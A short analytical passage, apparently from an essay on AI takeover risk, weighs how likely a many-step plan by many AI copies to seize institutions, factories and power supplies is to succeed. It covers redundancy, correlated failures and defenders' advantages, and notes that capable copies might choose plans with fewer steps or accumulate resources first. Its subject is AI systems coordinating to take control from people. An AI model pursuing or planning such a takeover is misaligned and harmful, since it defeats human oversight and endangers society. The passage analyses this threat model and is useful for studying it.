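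A plan that needs many actions to succeed together is much harder to carry out. If it has 1,000 necessary steps and each works 99.9% of the time, the whole plan works only 37% of the time. Assigning two copies to every step raises the plan's success rate to 99.9% if their failures are independent, but to only 90% if a tenth of the failures come from a mistake that both copies share. The copies also have to keep to the same version of the plan as circumstances change, and they may not be able to rehearse it.

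Those who fear large populations of copies can fairly reply that a capable group would choose plans with fewer necessary steps, or build up resources through divisible work until it no longer needed precise timing. Those who are less worried can reply that taking control of institutions, factories and power supplies involves many steps that affect each other, while people respond. A defender may need to stop only one necessary step to defeat a timed plan, but would have to stop every one of 100,000 separate attempts.
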